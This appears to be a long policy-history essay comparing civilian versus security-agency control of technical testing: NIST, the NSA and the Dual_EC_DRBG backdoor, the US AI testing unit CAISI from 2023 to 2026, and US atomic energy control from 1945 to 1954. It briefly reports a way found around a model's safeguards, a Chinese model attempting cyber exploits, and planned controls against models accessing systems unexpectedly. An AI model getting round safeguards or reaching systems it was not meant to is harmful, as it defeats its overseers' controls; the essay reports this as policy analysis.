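NIST chose its next major cipher very differently, through a public competition it announced in 1997. Entrants had to publish their designs and let anyone use the design for free if it won. The new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard, would replace the old Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit key had become too short. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine that found a key in less than three days.

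Fifteen designs entered the first round in 1998. Cryptographers around the world, including the rival teams, tried to break them and discussed the results at open conferences. The NSA was one reviewer among many. NIST cut the field to five in 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons. The standard was formally approved in November 2001 and took effect in 2002. In 2003 the government approved the cipher for protecting classified information.

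The competition weakens the claim that NIST could not do its work without deferring to the NSA. NIST still had few cryptographers of its own, but it drew on hundreds of outside experts whose arguments everyone could check. It could do this partly because academic cryptography had grown enormously since the 1970s, so the NSA's argument had been stronger when the dispute began. An open contest also needs time and many willing experts, so NIST could not organise one for every technical component.

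### The random number generator

One of those components was the random number generator. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the other three, which made its inclusion puzzling.

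The generator depended on fixed numbers in the standard. In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose those numbers could have kept a matching secret that let them predict the generator's output. They did not allege that anyone had done so. NIST left the generator in the standard, and some companies built it into their products. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

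*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) cites a September 2013 New York Times report that the NSA could defeat basic privacy safeguards on the web. The report drew on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described an effort to influence commercial encryption standards, which the newspaper linked to the generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST soon advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014.

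The NSA has never confirmed that it held the secret, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. But the leaked documents and the agency's promotion of such a slow design make an innocent explanation hard to believe. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as outsiders found the possible trapdoor.

NIST published this standard only five years after running a model open competition, so the competition had not ended NIST's reliance on the NSA in other work. Outside experts found the problem and warned about it, but nothing obliged NIST to act, and it did not withdraw the generator for six years. In 2014, a panel that reviewed NIST's cryptographic work recommended that it hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

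## The US federal AI testing body, 2023 to 2026

The US government's main AI testing unit belongs to NIST, the civilian agency that agreed in 1989 to let the NSA review its security techniques before the public saw them. The unit opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then CAISSI in autumn 2026. It has never had the power to give orders. In 2026, after AI models became very good at finding flaws in software, officials in the White House and the security agencies took charge of most of the decisions its tests might have informed. They also reportedly told it to stop publishing.

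### An institute without a statute

The institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The institute's job was to help the government evaluate and understand the most advanced models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). The order also used the Defense Production Act to make companies that trained the largest models share some safety test results with the government.

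Congress passed no law to establish the institute. This made it quick to set up, but a president or a commerce secretary could change its name, leader or tasks without asking Congress. NIST's older work on computer security was better protected because it had a legal basis in the Computer Security Act.

The institute was also short of money. A 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million for it, and its parent agency, NIST, had little to spare. Goldman cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation that found NIST was understaffed in important areas of technology and many of its buildings were below acceptable standards.

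The testing body's main asset was access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could examine before and after release under agreements signed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests, and that the other frontier developers had not signed such agreements.

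### The first renaming

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, stepped down soon afterwards and later joined Anthropic. The company hired several former Biden officials, including Kelly, and Goldman thinks this may have soured its relations with Trump's technology advisers. Within weeks of the revocation, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

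In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, so the complaint fits Biden's AI policy in general better than the institute's work.

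Under its new mandate, CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would compare American models with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in foreign ones. It would also be industry's main contact in the government and would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. An office that tests companies' products while opposing foreign regulation of those products has a conflict of interest. The conflict is milder than it would be for a regulator, since CAISI could test only with the companies' consent.

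Lutnick's statement also put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks, which left room for another agency to lead the classified ones.

The renaming removed "safety" from the unit's title and narrowed its subjects, but CAISI continued to test models. In September 2025 it published an assessment that found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By early May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. In January 2026 Congress again provided up to $10 million. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

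### Mythos and the struggle over who tests

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos along with other models to find about 270 bugs. Attackers could search for flaws in the same way, which worried officials who had dismissed AI safety as an obstacle to innovation.

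The administration removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, in the same month, four days after he started. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Transformer attributes the removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. Neither explanation concerns his competence. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him.

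On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the testers could work in classified settings and study models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what the models can do with fewer restrictions. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

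Large companies seemed content with CAISI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the "right institutional home" for this work. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes developers' partnerships with CAISI as existing building blocks of a national safety system.

The opposition came from inside the government. Three days after the announcement, CAISI took down the web page about the new agreements. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. The newspaper's sources described the conflict between the Commerce Department and national security aides as a "knife fight". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had proposed a new model-testing centre under the director of national intelligence.

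Officials also disagreed about how strict any testing should be. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". A day later the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation.

Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should help assess models, because they know a lot about hacking, but should not control the whole process. Companies also worry that models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and the NSA is not expert in either.

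### The executive order of June 2026

The first draft of Trump's executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade him to reject it. Sacks dropped his opposition when the review period shrank to 30 days, and Trump signed the order on 2 June.

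The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave most of the work to three agencies. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse's members would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they were real and decide which repairs should go out first.

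The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, also had 30 days to issue binding directives to defend civilian government systems. It also had to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA then had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director would set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.

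Trump gave NIST only a consultative role in this design work. The order does not list NIST among the officials the NSA's director should consult about the threshold, and it does not mention CAISI. The civilian testers had spent more than two years gaining experience with frontier models, but the order gave them no assured role in deciding which models mattered.

The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might not be covered. CAISI's mandate covered more than cyber capabilities.

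The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not specify what happens if the government's testers are still worried after 30 days. The Brennan Center interprets the order to mean that a developer could release the model anyway, but might face legal and financial trouble.

It was uncertain whether the chosen agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets. The NSA had the strongest claim to the technical work, but it too had lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

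### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried it out. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and supported a role for it.

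Budd thought the order let the NSA's director decide both the threshold for what counts as dangerous and when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous about sharing, because the sentence that gives the director "such a determination" follows one that covers both the threshold and the sharing of results.

CAISI had good reason to leave out details that could help attackers, but it could still have published a model's overall results.

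The pause also conflicted with the administration's own plans. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and to publish the findings "as appropriate". In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing these findings as well, and asked Lutnick to justify this (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

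Khanna also asked about CAISI's leadership. Fall had resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official saying that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Khanna treated the departure as another White House removal. The public evidence does not show which account is right, but CAISI had lost two leaders in three months while the government was designing a testing system.

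### How a voluntary system gained force

On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security told the company to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version open to the public. In practice, the public, including American users, lost access to both models. Commerce allowed them back on 1 July, the legal publication Lawfare reported that October.

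Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon, which had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards. There was no agreed threshold, the classified process Trump had ordered did not yet exist, and export law was not written for this purpose. Transformer suggests the government may have acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company it disliked. Allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon dispute played a part.

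CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But according to Transformer, these evaluations had little effect on the decision. Cabinet members, business leaders and advisers close to the president competed to shape the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

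Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release, which Sam Altman called "bad news" because he had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a system is voluntary "in name only". A company that has just seen the government take a rival's best product off the market will hesitate to refuse a request. The center, a liberal institute and strong critic of Trump, concedes that the restriction of Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

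OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, and outsiders can't know how much Anthropic's experience influenced it, but the timing fits the center's account. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. OpenAI complied, however, and that protection helps only a company that is willing to sue the government while its product is on hold.

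Commerce had shown that the government could stop a model when it wanted to. But the best-placed testers had little influence over the decision, so the government might not stop the right models, and the system could frighten developers without making their models much safer.

### The unpublished framework and the second renaming

The 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. Three days later, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the resulting document, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration did not publish the document, and The Information reported in early November that the White House was still refusing to release information about it.

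Some of the framework's contents became known. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. It depends on developers' cooperation, so it was never likely to work for Chinese developers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the group behind the framework as led by the NSA. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

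Critics on the left and the right objected to the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned of abuse and cronyism, and asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm if the government had approved its model. The Center for American Progress imagined an administration giving its own party's national committee early access to a new model, but not the other party's.

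No evidence has emerged that anyone has used the framework in this way, but outsiders would struggle to find out if someone had. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers who saw them could train their models to pass. Publishing the rules about who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object would carry much less risk, and the companies that attended the meeting already know at least some of those rules.

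On 29 September Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Soon afterwards CAISI was renamed for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

A more important change came in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

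This argument is reasonable, given how little CAISI's work had counted in June. Moving the officials may well give the testers more influence. But the move also makes it harder for them to reach conclusions the White House dislikes, since their new managers would be among the people who use the results. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the unit. If so, the White House gained at least part of its control with the Commerce Department's agreement.

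### The Super Intelligence Force and the September accord

Meanwhile, the White House was asking developers to oversee themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" without proposing any.

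A few days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days while guarding against too much regulation. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make its report due around mid-February 2027.

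The Force commissioned a report on risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside panel (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), rather than giving the study to the intelligence agencies. The council will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models, a wider range of dangers than the June order's threshold covers.

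On 3 December the Force and the six signatories (xAI now appeared under the name of its owner, SpaceX) agreed at a meeting that by 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

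The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is any good. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company will also hire its own auditor, which creates the kind of financial dependence that Brundage and colleagues want to reduce. Private auditors could still learn a lot if they get deep access, but they would answer to the companies. The government's own testers work under a framework the public cannot read.

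### Takeover or justified response

These events can be read as the security agencies taking over AI testing from civilians. The NSA's director gained the power to set the threshold for covered models, the director of national intelligence now heads the main task force, and the civilian testers reportedly had to stop publishing. The situation closely resembles NIST's in 1989.

The other reading is that the government reacted sensibly to a new danger. Models that find software flaws could help hackers, and the NSA understands hacking better than anyone else in government. Testing these models may involve secret information about how foreign spies break into networks. CAISI, with about $15 million a year, could hardly do all this alone. Budd, who defended CAISI's right to publish, accepted most of this argument.

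The second reading explains why the NSA joined the testing, but Mythos did not require the White House to dismiss Burns after four days or CAISI to delete a page announcing agreements that companies had welcomed. This reading also does not explain the halt to reports on Chinese propaganda, which have little to do with hacking.

The takeover reading also has problems. The people who blocked or overruled CAISI were often political officials in the White House, and no single security agency was in charge. Sacks, who wanted less regulation, helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A bureau of the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, imposed the restriction on Anthropic's models. Zegart's theory predicts that departments will fight over a new agency's territory, and some did, but the White House gained the most control.

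CAISI also kept working. In July 2026, weeks after the reported halt, it and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. They made this finding public even though it concerned the same capability that had supposedly made secrecy necessary.

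Publishing it was probably easier because the model was Chinese. The result embarrassed a foreign rival and revealed no American company's secrets. The reported pause may therefore have applied mainly to American models, though Khanna's complaint about the propaganda reports suggests that it was wider. Either way, the administration did not silence CAISI completely.

On 28 October, the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test developed with the government's testers that has 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might be dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and CAISSI was still part of NIST. The partnership began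 in February 2025, so it had survived both renamings.

The evidence fits a loss of authority at CAISI better than a loss of function. According to Reuters, CAISI still tests models and has a role in the voluntary framework. But it lacks a reliable way to ensure that its findings affect decisions, or to publish them when senior officials do not want it to. "Regulatory capture" describes this poorly, because the large developers mostly supported CAISI and no evidence shows that they tried to silence it.

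### The British comparison

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute dropped "safety" from its name, has no power to regulate and depends on companies for access. Yet it has kept publishing and seems to have more influence than CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. CAISI had either not done comparable work or not been able to make it public.

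Money accounts for part of this. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The British institute also has direct access to people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security authority.

The British institute is also close to the intelligence services. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, became its interim director. The institute gained the security agencies' expertise and continued to publish, which suggests that such agencies can get involved without silencing civilian testers. The US government instead set up a separate classified process and gave the civilian testers a smaller part in it.

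The comparison with the British institute has limits. Most of the companies it tests are American, so a critical finding causes fewer political problems in London than in Washington. The British government also had no feud with one of the main developers. The institute's mandate also narrowed when it turned to security.

Some members of Congress want to give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would write the unit's role into law, authorise $20 million for it, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A larger draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and put the unit in charge of licensing private auditors, but it lost the support of most Democrats because of a clause overriding state laws.

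A statute would make it harder for a president to reshape the unit without Congress, though it could not force anyone to follow the testers' advice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might rise suddenly if "some scary thing happens".

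## Civilian and military control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1954

Unlike CAISSI, the US Atomic Energy Commission and its scientific advisers had a detailed statute to protect them from the start. In 1946 Congress put civilians in charge of the atomic bomb and gave them a permanent scientific advisory committee. Less than four years later President Truman rejected the committee's most important recommendation, and in 1954 the Commission declared the committee's former chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a security risk.

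### The fight over the domestic law

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war, it helped draft the May-Johnson bill on the control of atomic energy. The bill would have created a commission with part-time members, who could have included serving officers. Congress and eventually Truman turned against the bill because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

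Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge had accepted military control during the war but wanted to exchange research freely in peacetime. They especially disliked the bill's penalties for security breaches, which went up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Some of their most eminent colleagues disagreed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable. But lobbying by the scientists who opposed it slowed the bill, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support in November 1945.

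On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill with a full-time civilian commission. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, thought the bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role. According to Atomic Archive, he also argued that part-time posts would attract more distinguished commissioners.

A spy scandal in February 1946 helped Groves's side. Congress tightened the bill's secrecy provisions, and an amendment by Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the Commission to consult this committee on military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, the secretary of war or of the navy could take the dispute to the president. Unlike the 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA, the law did not freeze the decision in the meantime. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist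 who had lobbied in Washington, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission it created was much more than an oversight body, since it owned the laboratories, factories and bombs. The president also appointed nine experts to a General Advisory Committee, which advised the Commission on scientific and technical matters. Oppenheimer became the committee's first chairman.

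### The plan for an international authority

Truman wanted the new Commission to be able to carry out any international agreement on inspection "at once", as he wrote in his *Letter to Senator McMahon*. The State Department was already working on a plan. Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, led a committee whose consultants included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, later the Commission's first chairman.

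In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs. The same uranium and factories could serve a power station or a bomb, so an inspector watching a national programme would have to guess what the government intended. They proposed that an international authority should own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and leave safer work to individual countries. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine or built a dangerous plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever the stated purpose. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but other countries would know and have time to respond.

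The plan's weak point was the transition to international control. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants warned that countries would need considerable time to adopt the plan and more time to put it into operation. The United States would keep its bombs during much of that period.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. He reasoned that a treaty is worth little if the country that breaks it can veto the response. Acheson and Lilienthal feared that the changes would make a Soviet refusal more likely.

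Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Both governments had serious security reasons for their positions. The Soviet army in Europe was much larger than the American one, and the bomb was the main American counterweight. If the United States had given it up before inspection worked, it would have had to trust a closed dictatorship. Soviet leaders would have had to open their territory and uranium deposits to an authority in which countries friendly to the United States held a majority, while the United States kept its bombs and its knowledge of how to make more. Stalin was also building his own bomb and did not want to stop. Each side wanted the other to take the risk first, and the same problem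 recurred in later attempts at international inspection.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because control without the Soviet Union was pointless. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That November a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists quoted Chester Barnard, who had helped write the original plan and now thought American tactics had to change.

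### The committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test came at a bad time for the Commission. That spring its staff had lost track of a bottle holding 289 grams of uranium and had waited seven weeks to call the FBI. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and led months of hearings. Most of the uranium turned up, and the majority of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy cleared the Commission. But according to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the hearings left Lilienthal exhausted and the Commission "confused and cautious".

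Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. A week later Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, drafted a memorandum calling for a "quantum jump" in weapons. He meant the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse forms of hydrogen and release far more energy. Scientists had studied the idea since 1942, but nobody knew how to make it work.

The Commission asked its advisers what the country should do, and eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October. None would endorse a high-priority programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but saw no way to be sure without building and testing one. The bomb would probably need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and making it would take up reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium for ordinary atomic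 bombs.

Their other main reason was that a bomb devastating hundreds of square miles could not spare civilians. Adding more cheap fuel would make the explosion larger, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. Smaller versions would be possible, but the committee saw no chance that they would be an economical alternative to existing bombs.

All eight opposed an all-out effort "at the present moment". Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote in an annex that the United States should never produce the weapon. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a Soviet test, even without inspectors.

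The committee also recommended more atomic weapons for the battlefield, studies of how to expand production and a new reactor to supply neutrons, so it was not advising disarmament.

### How the advice lost

Strauss had started bypassing his colleagues before the committee met. On 5 October he had lunch with Sidney Souers, who headed the National Security Council's staff. Souers then found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman wanted Strauss to bring the issue to the White House quickly.

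The campaign for the hydrogen bomb began mostly with civilians, who then recruited the military. Edward Teller, the physicist most committed to the weapon, worked with Lawrence and Luis Alvarez of the Berkeley laboratory. Lawrence and Alvarez flew to Washington, lobbied officials and had lunch with McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee. Lawrence also asked a general to help persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to issue a formal requirement for the bomb. Strauss himself pointed out in November that the Commission did not know whether the military wanted the bomb. When the Joint Chiefs met the advisers, the Chiefs' chairman, General Omar Bradley, said the bomb's main advantage would be psychological.

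The Commission itself was divided over the Super. Lilienthal's memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* presented both sides to Truman. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to go ahead with development if the approach failed and the Defense Department agreed.

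McMahon, who had fought for civilian control three years earlier, made the fullest case against the advisers. In his letter to Truman, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, he argued that they were inconsistent in calling the Super a new kind of horror while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could do its military work. By his figures, it would take about 143 existing bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage, and reminded Truman of the wartime bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. He also thought it odd to accept a "mere paper pledge" from Moscow after three years of insisting on strict controls.

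The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Defense Secretary Louis Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. They wanted to find out whether it could be built.

Another complaint was that the scientists had exceeded their role. Strauss (1949), in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, wrote that the Commission was competent to judge feasibility, materials and time, but that the Defense Department should judge military value and the State Department the effect on allies. Hewlett and Duncan partly agree, arguing that advisers who opposed the bomb on non-technical grounds gave up the protection that technical advisers enjoy. They are probably right as a matter of tactics. But it is unfair to blame the committee's members for answering, because the Commission had explicitly asked them whether the country would use such a weapon and what its military worth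 would be.

Truman referred the question to Johnson, Lilienthal and Acheson, who was by then secretary of state. In their working group, the Defense Department got all the Commission's technical information and gave almost no military estimates in return. Hewlett and Duncan recount that the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the advisers' position in January 1950, and that Johnson arranged for Bradley to brief McMahon's committee on it. When Lilienthal asked to show the critique to Oppenheimer's committee, he learned that Truman considered it "confidential advice to the President". The advisers therefore could not read or answer the critique, although members of Congress could hear it.

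The Joint Chiefs' critique was more moderate than McMahon's letter. They saw no need for a "crash" programme and wanted research on feasibility and some planning for production. Oliver Buckley, one of the advisers, had also favoured a thorough study without an all-out effort. A compromise on research might have been possible, but the Chiefs and the advisers never debated one.

On 31 January 1950 the three officials met to settle their recommendation. Acheson's draft deferred any decision on producing the bomb, but Johnson had that clause removed. Lilienthal still had doubts but signed. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had directed the Commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal, in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he let the Commission and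 the Defense Department jointly decide the scale and pace of the work. In March, after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had worked on the wartime bomb, Truman approved preparations for production.

### Whether Soviet progress proved the advisers wrong

The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. McMahon and Strauss had judged Soviet ability better than the six signers of the majority annex, who thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would succeed within a decade.

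They were probably right about Soviet intentions too. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, later wrote that nothing would have persuaded Stalin to stop, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence that American restraint alone would not have stopped the Soviet program.

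It is unclear whether waiting would have been dangerous. Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He was the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, so he was no opponent of nuclear weapons. In November 1952 the United States tested a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. The country could therefore have answered the Soviet bomb without a Super, as the advisers had said, and would have had some time to catch up. But a president in 1950 could not have known how much time, and American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic test.

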